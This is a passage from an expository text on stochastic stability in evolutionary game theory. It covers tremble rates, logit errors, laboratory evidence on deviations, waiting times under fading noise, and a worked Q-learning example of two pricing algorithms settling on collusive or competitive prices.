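Bergin and Lipman prove that this freedom exists in any learning process with finitely many states, for almost any way of adding trembles. The trembles must make it possible to get from every state to every other, their effect must fade smoothly as their rates go to zero, and the rate in a state must affect only moves out of that state. Under these conditions, one can choose tremble rates, all going to zero, that make the long-run shares of time converge to any division the process could sustain without trembles, such as 30 percent at 8 and 70 percent at 6.

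With two conventions, if people tremble everywhere except in one of them, they eventually reach that convention and stay there forever. As the theorist gradually changes the rates from those with no trembles in the 8 convention to those with no trembles in the 6 convention, the shares of time spent in each change continuously, so they pass through every division in between, however small the rates are. With more conventions, the proof uses a fixed-point theorem.

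Vanishing trembles therefore rule out nothing unless we restrict how their rates vary. Bergin and Lipman compare this to Selten's definition, which also allows any sequence of vanishing trembles. They conclude that economists need a theory of why people tremble before they can defend a particular prediction.

### Constants and powers

Unequal tremble rates do not always change the result. Suppose people in the 8 basin always tremble a tenth as often as people in the 6 basin, so that their rate is ε/10. The ratio of time at 8 to time at 6 is then about

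(40/61)·10⁴⁰·ε²¹.

Although the factor 10⁴⁰ is huge, it stays fixed while ε²¹ goes to zero, so the 6 convention still survives. Multiplying a tremble rate by a constant doesn't change the resistance of any transition, but raising the rate to a power multiplies the resistance, which is why the earlier change reversed the result.

Constants do matter if ε is fixed. In this example, the population spends more time at 8 than at 6 whenever ε is above about 1.3 percent. Azomahou and Opolot (2014), in *Epsilon-stability and the speed of learning in network games*, give a three-player example in which leaving convention A directly takes three simultaneous trembles and leaving convention B takes only one, so A is stochastically stable. But if each player trembles away from A with probability 0.9 percent and away from B with probability one in ten million, the players spend 71 percent of their time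 at B. When Azomahou and Opolot make the tremble rate at A a hundred times lower, they have to make the rate at B a million times lower, one in ten trillion, to get nearly the same result.

### Mistakes that cost more

One response to Bergin and Lipman is to derive tremble rates from the cost of a mistake. In 2002, van Damme and Jörgen Weibull modelled players who can make mistakes less likely by taking more care. For example, suppose a mistake would lower a player's payoff by d, and keeping its probability down to p requires effort worth δ·ln(1/p). The player minimises

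p·d + δ·ln(1/p),

which gives p = δ/d, as long as d is larger than δ. As care becomes cheaper, δ goes to zero and mistakes vanish, but their rates in different states remain constant multiples of each other. The 6 convention therefore survives again. Van Damme and Weibull's theory likewise supports the selection of the risk-dominant equilibrium in two-action coordination games.

In 1993, Lawrence Blume applied the logit rule to games played in large populations. Goeree and colleagues used the same rule to explain broken herds. When λ is large, a mistake that lowers the payoff by d has a probability of about e^(−λd), so doubling the loss squares the probability. Mistakes with different losses therefore vanish at different speeds, which is what Bergin and Lipman needed for their reversal.

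In the 8/6 game, however, the logit rule favours the 6 convention even more strongly than equally likely trembles do. The first person to leave the 8 convention loses 4, since action 2 pays 4 there instead of 8. Each further departure costs less, and at the edge of the basin the cost is zero. If N people revise one at a time, leaving therefore takes 0.4N mistakes with an average cost of 2. Leaving the 6 convention takes 0.6N mistakes with an average cost of 3. The probabilities of leaving are roughly

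- e^(−0.8λN) for the 8 convention
- e^(−1.8λN) for the 6 convention.

In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium has the larger basin because a player who deviates from it alone loses more. Making mistakes rarer when they cause larger losses therefore reinforces the result. Bergin and Lipman's reversal depends instead on people trembling less when they earn more. People in the 8 convention earn more than people in the 6 convention, but they lose less by deviating.

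### Deviations on purpose

Some deviations are attempts to get a better deal. In the simplest model of this, people deviate only towards conventions that would pay them more. In the 8/6 game, people who earn 6 sometimes try action 1, but nobody who earns 8 tries action 2. The population therefore never leaves the 8 convention once it gets there.

The result is less obvious when people disagree about which convention is better. *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* (Hwang, Lim and colleagues, 2018) studies two groups whose members meet in pairs. Each member of a pair proposes a contract, and both earn nothing unless their proposals match. For example, suppose a contract that gives landowners t leaves tenants 10 − t²/40, so landowners can get at most 20 and tenants at most 10. If the groups are large and equal in size, and there are many contracts to choose from, the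 paper's general results imply the following outcomes.

| Deviations | Landowners get | Tenants get |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely, in both directions | 12.4 | 6.2 |
| Equally likely, only towards contracts the deviator prefers | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| Rarer if they cost more, in both directions | 10 | 7.5 |
| Rarer if they cost more, only towards contracts the deviator prefers | 8.3 | 8.3 |

The first contract gives each group the same fraction of the most it could get, and the second maximises the product of the two payoffs. Both results come from earlier work, and Hwang and colleagues add the other two. The last case leads to equality because a person who deviates alone loses their whole current payoff. The group that earns less has less to lose, so its members are more likely to deviate. The contract that lasts longest is therefore the one that gives the worse-off group as much as possible.

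*Positive feedback in coordination games* (2017) applies the logit rule to bargaining in which people get what they ask for as long as their demands don't add up to more than the total. The surviving division maximises the product of the payoffs if people deviate by asking for either more or less, but it is more equal if they deviate only by asking for more.

Deliberate deviations can also preserve inequality if the poorer group is much larger. Suppose one contract pays everybody 5 and another pays landowners 7 and tenants 2. Only tenants try to leave the unequal contract, and landowners give in once more than 7/12 of the tenants insist on equality. Only landowners try to leave the equal contract, and tenants give in once more than 5/7 of the landowners insist on the unequal one. If the groups are equal in size and deviations equally likely, the equal contract survives. But with 100 landowners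 and 1,000 tenants, 584 tenants must deviate to end the unequal contract and only 72 landowners to end the equal one, so the unequal contract survives despite its lower total payoff. Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2017), in *Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions*, use this effect to explain how unequal and inefficient customs can last without support from formal institutions.

### How people err in the laboratory

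Rare deviations can decide what happens to a group. *Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions* (Mäs and Helbing, 2020) describes 20 people in a circle, alternately preferring red and blue, who each choose one of the two colours. Each person earns 1 for choosing their preferred colour and 1 for each of their four nearest neighbours who makes the same choice. If everyone chooses their preferred colour, each earns 3 and would earn only 2 by switching, so without trembles nobody changes. But if the two people on either side of someone who chose red switch from blue to red by mistake, the next people along the circle who chose blue would earn more by switching to red, and once they do, so would those beyond them. Eventually everybody chooses red and earns 4 or 5. If choosing the preferred colour earned 3 instead of 1, the same two mistakes would not spread.

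In Mäs and Helbing's two experiments, 96 percent of decisions were best responses. But a model in which everybody always chose the best response failed to predict what the groups did, and adding random deviations greatly improved its predictions. Mäs and Helbing also found that deviations that follow a pattern can lead to very different outcomes from random ones.

Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, looked for such patterns. 240 students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology took part in twelve sessions of 20. In each session, the students chose between actions a and b 200 times, and each student's payoff was the average from being matched with each of the other 19. One group preferred everyone to choose a, and the other preferred everyone to choose b. In the first of three games, eleven students earned 57 points if everyone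 chose a and 43 if everyone chose b, while the other nine earned 33 and 67. Before each choice, students saw how many people had chosen each action in the previous round.

More than 92 percent of choices were best responses to the previous round. When participants deviated, they tended strongly to choose the action that their own group preferred.

| Best response | Who deviated | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
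|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Students who preferred a | 2.3% | 1.4% | 6.5% |
| a | Students who preferred b | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.8% |
| b | Students who preferred b | 9.4% | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| b | Students who preferred a | 15.8% | 78.6% | 12.6% |

Students who deviated in one round deviated again in the next about half the time, compared with 3 or 4 percent for those who had not, so the deviations were not independent slips either. Some students said in exit surveys that they had deviated to show others they were unhappy with the current outcome. Deviations also became rarer as the session went on.

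Lim and Neary found that students deviated less when the best response paid more, but that the payoff from the deviation made no difference. Under the logit rule, both payoffs should matter, and no session showed both effects in the expected direction. However, the evidence that the best-response payoff mattered comes mainly from the third game. In the other two games, the estimates pooled across sessions were not clearly different from zero.

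The students moved between basins of attraction at least five times in every session and 27 times in one. In each game, they eventually settled on the convention that equally likely trembles would select, even though their own deviations were not equally likely. This is weak support for the theory, because 200 rounds are too few to test a prediction about the very long run.

Mäs and Nax (2016), in *A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games*, found a clearer effect of cost. Their participants interacted in networks, and again 96 percent of choices were best responses. People deviated less often when deviating lowered their payoff more. How often they deviated also varied with their past payoffs in a way that suggests trial and error, and some people deviated more than others. Mäs and Nax found little evidence that deviations came in clusters. Participants didn't know the structure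 of the network or each other's payoffs, which may have given them less reason to use repeated deviations as signals. Lim and Neary argue that their own experiment could measure the effect of cost more reliably because it had 80 payoff levels, while half of the treatments in the network experiment had only six.

With two actions, there is only one way to deviate, so it is hard to tell an attempt to get a better deal from an ordinary mistake. Hwang and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with more than two contracts, in which a deviator could ask for either more or less. They could interpret 83 percent of deviations as attempts to get more, and costly deviations were rarer. Participants knew nothing about their partners' possible payoffs, so they could not have been trying to divide the money fairly. These findings favour the equal contract among the four in the table of landowners and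 tenants.

In *Equilibrium Selection in Network Coordination Games*, experienced participants coordinated on the payoff-dominant equilibrium even though it was not risk-dominant. Their reactions to deviations cast doubt on the idea that noise favours the risk-dominant equilibrium. Frydman and Nunnari (2025), in *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, attribute nearly half of the variability in their participants' behaviour to imprecise thinking about the game. Participants coordinated more often when payoffs came from a narrower range, so an error rate measured for a game in one context may not apply to the same game in another.

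### Exploring less when payoffs are high

Yang and Wu (2025), in *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, build a learning rule in which players explore less when they earn more. Each player has a belief about how the others behave and chooses something close to a best response for many rounds. From time to time, the player tests the belief against what the others have done. If the belief fails the test, the player draws a new one at random. If it passes, the player may still explore by drawing a new belief, with probability

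ξ^f(u),

where u is the payoff the player expects, f is an increasing function, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1. As ξ goes to zero, exploration vanishes, and it vanishes faster for players who expect more.

Suppose two players use this rule in the 8/6 game, with f(u) equal to u. Each explores with probability ξ⁸ if they earn 8 and ξ⁶ if they earn 6. One exploring player can upset either convention. The explorer's new belief can lead to different actions, so the other player's belief fails its next test, and both players may then draw beliefs that lead to any equilibrium. The resistance is therefore 8 for leaving the 8 convention and 6 for leaving the 6 convention. The game also has an equilibrium in which both players randomise and earn 4.8, which is even easier to leave. The 8 convention survives because it is the hardest of the three to leave.

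This result depends on both the payoffs and how few people it takes to upset a convention. If a hundred best responders trembled with probabilities ξ⁸ and ξ⁶ in the two basins, α would be 8/6, or about 1.33. That is below the cutoff of 1.525, so the 6 convention would survive.

The player who earns least is the most likely to explore. Yang and Wu prove that if all players use the same f, the surviving outcomes are the approximate equilibria that are best for the worst-off player. The proof assumes that players respond almost optimally and can hold a wide enough range of beliefs.

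In one of their examples, two people choose between opera and football and earn nothing if they choose differently. If they both choose opera, the opera fan earns 2 and the football fan earns 1. If they both choose football, these payoffs are reversed. Both outcomes survive because the worse-off player earns 1 in each. But if the football fan acts slightly less satisfied, using f(u) = u − 0.1, the resistance of leaving the opera falls to 0.9 while the resistance of leaving the football stays at 1, so only football survives. As with Shah and Marden's two-mood rule, a player can gain by being harder to satisfy.

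Lim and Neary's results fit this rule better than the logit rule in one respect, because students deviated less when the best response had a higher payoff, regardless of the deviation's payoff. But the students also deviated towards the action they preferred, whereas Yang and Wu's players draw new beliefs that don't depend on which outcome they prefer.

### Mixed attitudes to risk

Even if everyone is equally likely to tremble, people may differ in how readily they respond to others' trembles. In the 8/6 game, the better convention survives if the whole population has a strong enough taste for risk. Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang (2026), in *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games*, show with an example using the same payoffs that a mixture of risk attitudes can lead to an outcome worse than either convention.

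| | Other chooses A | Other chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| A pays | 4 | 0 |
| B pays | 3 | 2 |

Of a hundred people, 30 are strongly risk-seeking and prefer A if more than about 2 percent of the population chooses it. The other 70 are risk-averse and prefer A only if more than about 88 percent choose it. Besides the two conventions, this population has a polarised equilibrium in which the 30 choose A and the 70 choose B.

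Three trembles are enough to move the population from everybody choosing B to the polarised state, because the risk-seekers then all prefer A. Returning takes 28. Moving from everybody choosing A to the polarised state takes 13 trembles, and returning takes 58. The lowest total resistance of a tree is 16 for the polarised state, 41 for everybody choosing B and 61 for everybody choosing A, so only the polarised state keeps a positive probability as the noise vanishes.

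The average payoff in this state is 1.97, compared with 2 if everybody chose B and 4 if everybody chose A. All hundred people would prefer that everybody chose A, even by their own standards for judging risk. In a large population, a polarised state can be the only state that survives only if the two groups' cutoffs are more than 50 percentage points apart and each group is large enough.

Mohammadi and colleagues also consider a planner who can change some people's attitude to risk, which is realistic if the players are trained machines. Suppose everybody starts risk-neutral and chooses B. If the planner makes between about 4 and 33 percent of a large population strongly risk-seeking, the population becomes polarised and earns less on average than before. Above one third, the convention in which everybody chooses A survives. In a population of a hundred, the planner has to change 34 people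 or add 51 risk-seeking newcomers. Making a smaller group even more risk-seeking does not help, because too many of the others would still prefer B.

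## How long does escape take, and does it still happen if trembles fade?

The last three sections described which conventions survive if time is unlimited. A smaller ε makes that prediction sharper but also lengthens the wait for escape.

Larger versions of the dormitory, with the same payoffs of 2 and 1, show how long escape can take. The average wait is one divided by the chance that enough students tremble in the same period. With 20 students and a tremble rate of 10 percent, at least seven must tremble at once to upset the worse convention. It lasts about 420 periods on average, and the better convention lasts about 4.6 billion. With 40 students and the same tremble rate, the worse convention lasts about 54,000 periods. The table also gives figures for a tremble rate of 1 percent.

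| Students | ε | Worse convention lasts | Better convention lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 420 periods | 4.6 billion |
| 20 | 1% | 1.4 billion | 2.7 × 10²³ |
| 40 | 10% | 54,000 | 3.1 × 10¹⁷ |
| 40 | 1% | 5.5 × 10¹⁷ | 9.4 × 10⁴³ |

If students reconsider once a month, 420 periods are 35 years and 1.4 billion periods are about 120 million years. Cutting ε from 10 to 1 percent lowers the share of time that 20 students spend in the worse convention from one part in 11 million to one part in 190 trillion. This improvement is too small to notice, but the same cut makes the wait to escape the worse convention more than three million times as long.

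Noise that varies over time involves the same trade-off. Suppose the ten students' tremble rate is either 0 or 20 percent in each period, with equal probability, instead of always 10 percent. Their chance of leaving the worse convention rises from 1.3 to about 6 percent per period, but their chance of leaving the better one becomes nearly 50 times as large. They therefore spend about 0.7 percent of their time in the worse basin, ten times as much as before. *A Note on Varying Mutation Rates in 2 × 2 Coordination Games* (Tieman and Houba, 1998) shows that a model with a fixed tremble rate equal to the average always underestimates the time spent in the equilibrium that is not risk-dominant.

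### The objection about time

Kreindler and Young (2011), in *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, say the approach is often criticized for the length of the wait. When noise is small, the time to leave the wrong equilibrium grows exponentially with the number of people. Azomahou and Opolot doubt that predictions that far ahead have any economic meaning. For their three-player example, they report simulated convergence times of over 10⁸ periods at ε = 1 percent and over 10¹⁵ at ε = 0.01 percent. The tremble rates in the example imply shorter waits, of a few million and a few trillion periods for each change of convention, but these are still far too long for three people.

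Real groups can move much faster. Lim and Neary's groups of 20 students changed basins at least five times in 200 rounds, because their deviations were frequent and far from independent. The model leaves out such behaviour because it assumes that trembles are rare and independent. Theorists have therefore looked for conditions under which the model itself gives shorter waits.

### When only the neighbours count

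*Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (Ellison, 1993) compares populations that differ in who meets whom. If everyone in a large population is equally likely to meet everyone else, history determines the outcome for any realistic length of time, but if people interact only with a few neighbours, trembles can change the outcome quickly.

Suppose a thousand people stand in a circle, and each plays the A-or-B game only with their two neighbours. They reconsider one at a time in random order, and a thousand decisions make a round. A is the best response if even one neighbour uses it, since A then earns 2 from that neighbour while B would earn only 1 from the other.

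Everyone starts with B, and one person trembles onto A. If this person reconsiders before either neighbour does, they go back to B. But two times out of three, a neighbour reconsiders first and switches to A. Both now have a neighbour who uses A, so they keep using it. The cluster then grows by about one person at each end per round, and only further trembles can shrink it.

At ε = 1 percent, about ten people tremble each round, so many clusters grow at the same time. Half the population uses A after about 10 rounds, and nine tenths after about 19. A million people would take no longer, because a larger circle has proportionally more clusters. If the thousand people responded to everybody else instead of to their neighbours, escape would take a number of rounds with nearly 400 digits.

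Fast change can leave people worse off. In the 8/6 game, a person with one neighbour on each action does better with action 2, so action 2 spreads. People in a circle who start out earning 8 each would lose that convention within about 20 rounds. Weidenholzer (2010), in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, describes models in which people can avoid this by moving away from neighbours who choose action 2 to a place where others choose action 1.

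Local interaction also partly answers Bergin and Lipman's objection that unequal tremble rates can reverse any result. With a hundred people in a circle, a single tremble can start the spread of action 2, but getting rid of it takes about 50. The convention that pays 8 would survive only if people in it trembled with a probability of roughly ε⁵⁰ or less, compared with ε elsewhere. Weidenholzer reports a general argument by Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi that in a large enough population of this kind, the prediction doesn't depend on how the noise works.

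The speed depends on the shape of the network. According to Kreindler and Young, Montanari and Saberi found in 2010 that close-knit groups speed up the change and that adding links to distant people slows it down. Diseases behave in the opposite way, because one contact is enough to pass on a virus. People change a convention only if a large enough share of their contacts have changed it, and distant links usually lead to people who haven't. But Montanari and Saberi let the noise vanish, so the wait is extremely long even where it does not grow with the population. At ε = 0.0001 percent, for example, a person whose neighbours all use B tries A once in a million decisions.

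Small samples can do the work of small neighbourhoods. In a result of Sandholm's that Kreindler and Young recount, people respond to a few randomly chosen members of a large population. If each person looks at two others in the A-or-B game, a single A user in the sample is enough. When a share x uses A, a sample contains at least one A user with probability

1 − (1 − x)² = 2x − x²,

which is always larger than x. If everyone reconsiders at once, an initial 1 percent of A users becomes more than 99 percent after nine rounds, without any trembles along the way.

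### A large change in small steps

As in the dormitory with three computers, a population can change faster if it can stop at other conventions along the way. Suppose the path from a bad convention to a good one requires six trembles in all. If they had to happen together, the wait at ε = 1 percent would be on the order of 1/ε⁶, or a trillion periods. Now suppose the path passes through two other conventions, each two trembles from the next, and that leaving either of them in any direction also takes two trembles. The modified coradius is then 6 − 2 − 2 = 2.

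Ellison proved that if the good convention's radius is larger than its modified coradius, the expected wait to reach it grows no faster than 1/ε raised to the modified coradius. In this example, the wait is on the order of 1/ε², or ten thousand periods when ε = 0.01.

The stops have to be stable enough to hold the population. If one tremble could send it back from either stop, the modified coradius would be 6 − 1 − 1 = 4 and the wait would be on the order of 100 million periods. Stops also cannot remove a large step, so the students who went from computer A to C by way of B still had to wait for 40 simultaneous trembles at B.

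When tremble rates differ between states, the path with the fewest trembles may not be the most likely one. Norman finds the most likely path by assigning each transition a distance equal to minus the logarithm of its probability. Multiplying probabilities then corresponds to adding distances, so the most likely path is the shortest one, and a standard shortest-path algorithm can find it.

### Does ε have to be small?

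Kreindler and Young ask whether one convention might already be clearly favoured at moderate levels of noise. In their model, everyone can meet everyone, people revise their actions one at a time, and mistakes follow the logit rule, so people make a mistake less often when it would lose them more payoff.

They find a critical noise level below which the wait for most people to adopt the better action grows exponentially with population size. Above it, the wait has an upper limit that doesn't depend on population size. They measure noise by the initial error rate, the chance that someone picks the better action while everybody else still uses the worse one. If this rate is above about 12 percent, change is fast however small the better action's advantage.

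The critical error rate is lower when A has a larger advantage over B. In Kreindler and Young's equations, it is about 4.3 percent when A pays 2 and B pays 1. With those payoffs and an initial error rate of 5 percent, a large population would take about 15 revisions per person to go from nobody using A to 90 percent using it. At 1 percent, the same population would in practice stay with B forever. Kreindler and Young give 20 to 50 revisions per person as typical for error rates around 5 percent, which is similar to the waits in Ellison's neighbourhoods.

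Although change is fast at 5 percent, the prediction is still precise. In the long run, about 99.7 percent of people use A, because a mistake lowers a person's payoff by about 2 once everybody else uses A, compared with 1 at the start.

The result depends on the logit rule, or another that responds smoothly to payoffs. Each person who switches to A reduces the payoff the next person would lose by choosing A by mistake, so mistakes become more common as A spreads. If trembles were equally likely whatever the payoffs, 5 percent of people would use A at any time, and the population would have to wait for chance to bring that share up to a third. Kreindler and Young note that the logit equations also apply if people never err but have permanently different tastes, and some like A enough to choose it first. Modest differences in taste may therefore be a more realistic source of fast change than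 a high rate of error.

### When one tremble at a time is enough

Trembles may also become rarer as people gain experience, as they did for the players who experimented with probability 1/t in games played in sequence. Whether people still escape then depends on how fast the tremble rate falls.

The main tool is the Borel–Cantelli lemma, used here for a sequence of independent events. With probability one, infinitely many of the events happen if the sum of their probabilities is infinite, and only finitely many happen if the sum is finite.

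Consider the bandit player whose risky action has failed in the first period and who now prefers the safe one. From period 2 on, the player trembles with probability 1/t in period t. The chance of not having trembled by period T is

(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/3)…(1 − 1/T) = 1/T,

which goes to zero. Since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … is infinite, the player also keeps getting new evidence about the risky action for as long as it looks worse, and eventually learns that it is better. The cost of trembling fades too. With a fixed ε, the player lost 0.15ε per period for ever, but now the average loss goes to zero.

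If the tremble rate is 1/t² instead, the sum is finite, and the chance of never trembling again is

(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)… = 1/2.

The first trial fails for 40 percent of players, so at least 20 percent of all players stay with the worse action for good.

Escape under the 1/t rule can be slow. A player who kept preferring the safe action would try the risky one only about 13 times between period 2 and period 1,000,000. These few tries often suffice, because one success after the initial failure raises the estimate to 1/2, above the safe payoff of 0.45.

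### When people must tremble together

The ten students need four simultaneous trembles to leave the worse convention and seven to leave the better one. Let their tremble rate in period t be t^(−c), where a larger c means that trembles fade faster. For large t, the chances of leaving are about

- 210·t^(−4c) for the worse convention
- 120·t^(−7c) for the better one.

The sum of t^(−p) over all periods is infinite if p is at most 1 and finite if p is above 1. This gives three ranges of p.

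| c | In the worse convention | In the better convention |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/7 | The students always leave eventually | They always leave eventually, but spend a growing share of time here |
| Above 1/7, up to 1/4 | They always leave eventually | They leave only finitely often |
| Above 1/4 | They may stay for ever | They may stay for ever |

In the middle range, the students eventually settle in the better convention permanently, which cannot happen if trembles stay constant. If trembles fade faster, the outcome depends on history again. Suppose c is 1/2 and the students are using the worse computer in period 1,000, when their tremble rate is about 3.2 percent. The chance that they never leave it is more than 80 percent.

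*Evolution with Changing Mutation Rates* (Robles, 1998) studied fading trembles in the model of Mailath and colleagues. *On the Occupation Measure of Evolution Models with Vanishing Mutations* (Benaïm, Bravo and Faure, 2026) restates the result that the starting point stops mattering if c times the smallest coradius of any convention is at most 1. The probability of each state then approaches the same limit as when the tremble rate is constant over time and that constant is taken toward zero. In the dormitory the smallest coradius is 4, so the condition is that c is at most 1/4, which agrees with the sums.

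Robles also found that the condition becomes more restrictive as the population grows. In a large population where everyone meets everyone, trembles must fade extremely slowly to guarantee escape. For example, a hundred students need 34 trembles to leave the worse convention, so c can be at most 1/34. Even at c = 1/34, the tremble rate takes 10³⁴ periods to fall to 10 percent.

By contrast, when people on a circle respond only to their neighbours, a single tremble can start the spread of A however many people there are. The smallest coradius is 1, so escape still happens if the tremble rate falls as fast as 1/t, the same limit as for the lone learner.

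### A population that remembers the date

Pak (2008), in *Stochastic stability and time-dependent mutations*, extended the result to a much wider class of learning processes. The tremble rate must fall slowly enough, and the total size of its rises and falls must be finite. How slowly it must fall depends on the smallest coradius and on how the process moves within the set of states that has it.

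One of Pak's examples, which Benaïm and colleagues retell, shows why those movements matter. Two players earn 2 and 1 if their actions match and nothing if they don't. Each matches the other's last action, so mismatched players keep swapping actions. Players tremble with probability ε if they earned less than the other player and ε² otherwise. When the players match, the one who earned 1 ends the match with probability ε. When they mismatch, both earn nothing, so each trembles with probability only ε². As ε goes to zero, the two spend almost all their time mismatched, which is the worst outcome for both.

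Swapping has a coradius of 1, so Robles's condition would allow c to be as high as 1. But if c is above 1/2, the sum of the probabilities t^(−2c) is finite, and from some date on nothing interrupts the swapping. History then permanently determines which of the two mismatches occurs in even periods. Pak's theorem guarantees that the starting point stops mattering, but it applies only if c is at most 1/3. Each mismatch still occurs half the time, so history matters only for predicting which one occurs on a particular date.

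### Cooling a population slowly

Engineers had met the same problem in simulated annealing, a method by which a computer searches for the solution that minimizes a function. The program sometimes accepts a worse solution to escape local minima. It accepts an increase of h in the function with probability e^(−h/T), where T is called the temperature, and it lowers T as the search goes on. If ε = e^(−1/T), this probability is ε^h, so h plays the same role as a number of trembles.

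In 1988 Bruce Hajek proved how slowly the temperature has to fall. Let d be the depth of the deepest trap that doesn't contain a best solution. If the temperature in step t is k/ln t, the probability that the search is at a best solution goes to one only if k is at least d. This temperature corresponds to a tremble rate of ε = t^(−1/k). The worse convention in the dormitory is a trap of depth 4, so the tremble rate can fall no faster than t^(−1/4), which agrees with the sums and with Robles.

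*Waiting times in evolutionary dynamics with time-decreasing noise* uses results on simulated annealing to answer the objection about time. With constant trembles, the expected wait goes to infinity as ε goes to zero, but it can stay finite when trembles fade over time. Suppose c is 1/4 and the ten students begin in the worse convention in period 10,000, when their tremble rate is 10 percent. They leave after about 80 periods on average, so it doesn't matter how rare trembles become later.

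This answer works only if the population faces its choice while trembles are still common. If the students were in the worse convention in period 100 million, when the tremble rate has fallen to 1 percent, they would have an even chance of still being in it 350,000 periods later.

### Shares of time

Robles and Pak study the probability that a population is in a given state at a late date. Benaïm and colleagues study the share of past periods that a population has spent in each state, and show that small steps allow trembles to fade faster. In one of their examples, the states form a line, and the population can move only one place at a time. Suppose the middle state is ten places from either end, a move towards it takes one tremble, and a move away from it takes two.

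Getting from an end to the middle takes ten trembles, so Robles's condition would require c to be at most 1/10. But the population never has to wait for more than one tremble at a time. Benaïm and colleagues prove that for every c below 1, the share of time it spends in the middle goes to one with probability one. The limit on c depends on what they call the energy barrier, which is never larger than the smallest coradius and can be much smaller when a population moves in steps.

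If trembles fade exactly as fast as 1/t, the share of time the population spends in each convention may never settle at a predictable value. Suppose two conventions are equally good, and one tremble is enough to move the population from either to the other. The chance that the population stays where it is between period T and period 2T is about one half, however large T is. Each stay can therefore last as long as the whole history before it, so the shares keep swinging. Benaïm and colleagues report earlier work showing that the shares remain random at any late date. If trembles fade more slowly than 1/t, the shares converge to those for constant, very rare trembles. If trembles fade faster, the population eventually stops moving, and where it stops depends partly on where it began.

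A growing population can have the same effect as fading trembles. Benaïm and colleagues cite a study in which populations that grow at least logarithmically settle on a single equilibrium. Suppose the dormitory's tremble rate stays at 10 percent and newcomers adopt whichever computer is the best response. The chance that N students leave the worse convention in a given period falls roughly like e^(−0.2N). If N grows faster than about 5 times the logarithm of t, these chances have a finite sum, and the students may keep the worse computer for ever. At that rate of growth, the dormitory would have only about 70 students after a million periods.

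## What happens when pricing algorithms explore at random?

In the models so far, trembles stand for people's mistakes or curiosity. Programmers deliberately make pricing programs tremble by having them try a random price now and then. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, report that a third of Amazon's largest third-party sellers used pricing software by 2015. They also cite a study of German petrol stations, where learning software raised profit margins only when several competitors used it. Economists therefore ask whether such programs can learn to keep prices high without an agreement between the firms.

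A seller's price is wrong here if it is not a best response to the rival's price. Two sellers who both charge a high price earn more than they would by competing, so this kind of lock-in hurts their customers, not the sellers. Trembles that end it help customers and reduce the sellers' profits.

### Q-learning with two sellers

Many of these studies use Q-learning, in which a program keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, for each price it can charge. The estimate covers the profit in the current period plus discounted later profits. With ε-greedy exploration, the program charges the price with the highest estimate unless it trembles onto a random one. It then updates the estimate of the price it charged, and no other:

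new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × highest estimate).

The learning rate α determines how far one result moves the estimate, and δ is the discount factor.

Suppose two sellers have no costs and can charge 4, 6 or 10. The cheaper one sells one unit, and at equal prices each sells half a unit. If both charge 10, each earns 5, and a seller who undercuts with 6 earns 6. If both charge 6, each earns 3, and undercutting with 4 earns 4. If both charge 4, each earns 2, and a seller who charges more sells nothing. Both charging 4 is therefore the only Nash equilibrium.

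Let α and δ both be ½. Sellers who have charged 10 for a long time value that price at 5/(1 − ½) = 10. Suppose both value a price of 6 at 8 and a price of 4 at 7. Both keep charging 10, the price they value most, until seller 2 trembles and charges 6.

In round 1, seller 2 earns 6 and seller 1 earns nothing. Seller 2's estimate for a price of 6 becomes ½ × 8 + ½ × (6 + ½ × 10) = 9.5. Seller 1's estimate for a price of 10 falls to ½ × 10 + ½ × (0 + ½ × 10) = 7.5, so seller 1 now prefers 6.

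In round 2, seller 1 charges 6, while seller 2 returns to 10, the price for which it still has the highest estimate. Seller 1 earns 6, and its estimate for a price of 6 becomes ½ × 8 + ½ × (6 + ½ × 8) = 9. Seller 2 earns nothing, and its estimate for a price of 10 falls to 7.5.

| | Seller 1 charges | Its estimates of 4, 6 and 10 | Seller 2 charges | Its estimates of 4, 6 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
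| Start | 10 | 7, 8, 10 | 10 | 7, 8, 10 |
| Round 1 | 10 | 7, 8, 7.5 | 6 (tremble) | 7, 9.5, 10 |
| Round 2 | 6 | 7, 9, 7.5 | 10 | 7, 9.5, 7.5 |

Both sellers now prefer 6. They charge it for three rounds and earn only 3 each time, which lowers their estimates of 6 to 7.27 and 7.48. Both estimates are below 7.5, so both sellers return to 10 in the same round, and the profits there restore their estimates of 10. The tremble has caused a brief price war, after which the only difference is that both sellers have lower estimates of 6.

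### Six trembles to the competitive price

In *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024, latest version August 2026), Xu and Zhao analyse sellers of this kind, who keep estimates but no record of past prices. They first prove that without exploration the sellers always settle on a common price, which can be any price on the list. Different prices cannot last, because the seller with the higher price earns nothing and its estimate for that price falls until another looks better.

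They then let both sellers explore at a constant rate ε and take ε to zero. Only one state keeps a positive share of time in this limit, which makes it the only stochastically stable state, and in it both sellers charge the lowest price. In the earlier models, vanishing trembles selected among several equilibria. This model has only one equilibrium, and trembles lead the sellers to it from shared prices that are not equilibria.

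The proof must handle price wars that end with a return to a high price. In the example, suppose seller 2 trembles onto 6 each time prices have settled, and seller 1 never trembles. Repeating the calculation gives the following results.

| Trembles so far | Common price | Seller 1's estimate of 4 | Seller 1's estimate of 6 | Seller 2's estimate of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 10 | 7 | 7.27 | 7.48 |
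| 2 | 10 | 7 | 7.27 | 9.24 |
| 3 | 10 | 5.55 | 5.21 | 5.31 |
| 4 | 10 | 5.55 | 5.21 | 8.16 |
| 5 | 10 | 5.55 | 5.21 | 9.58 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 3.91 | 3.49 |

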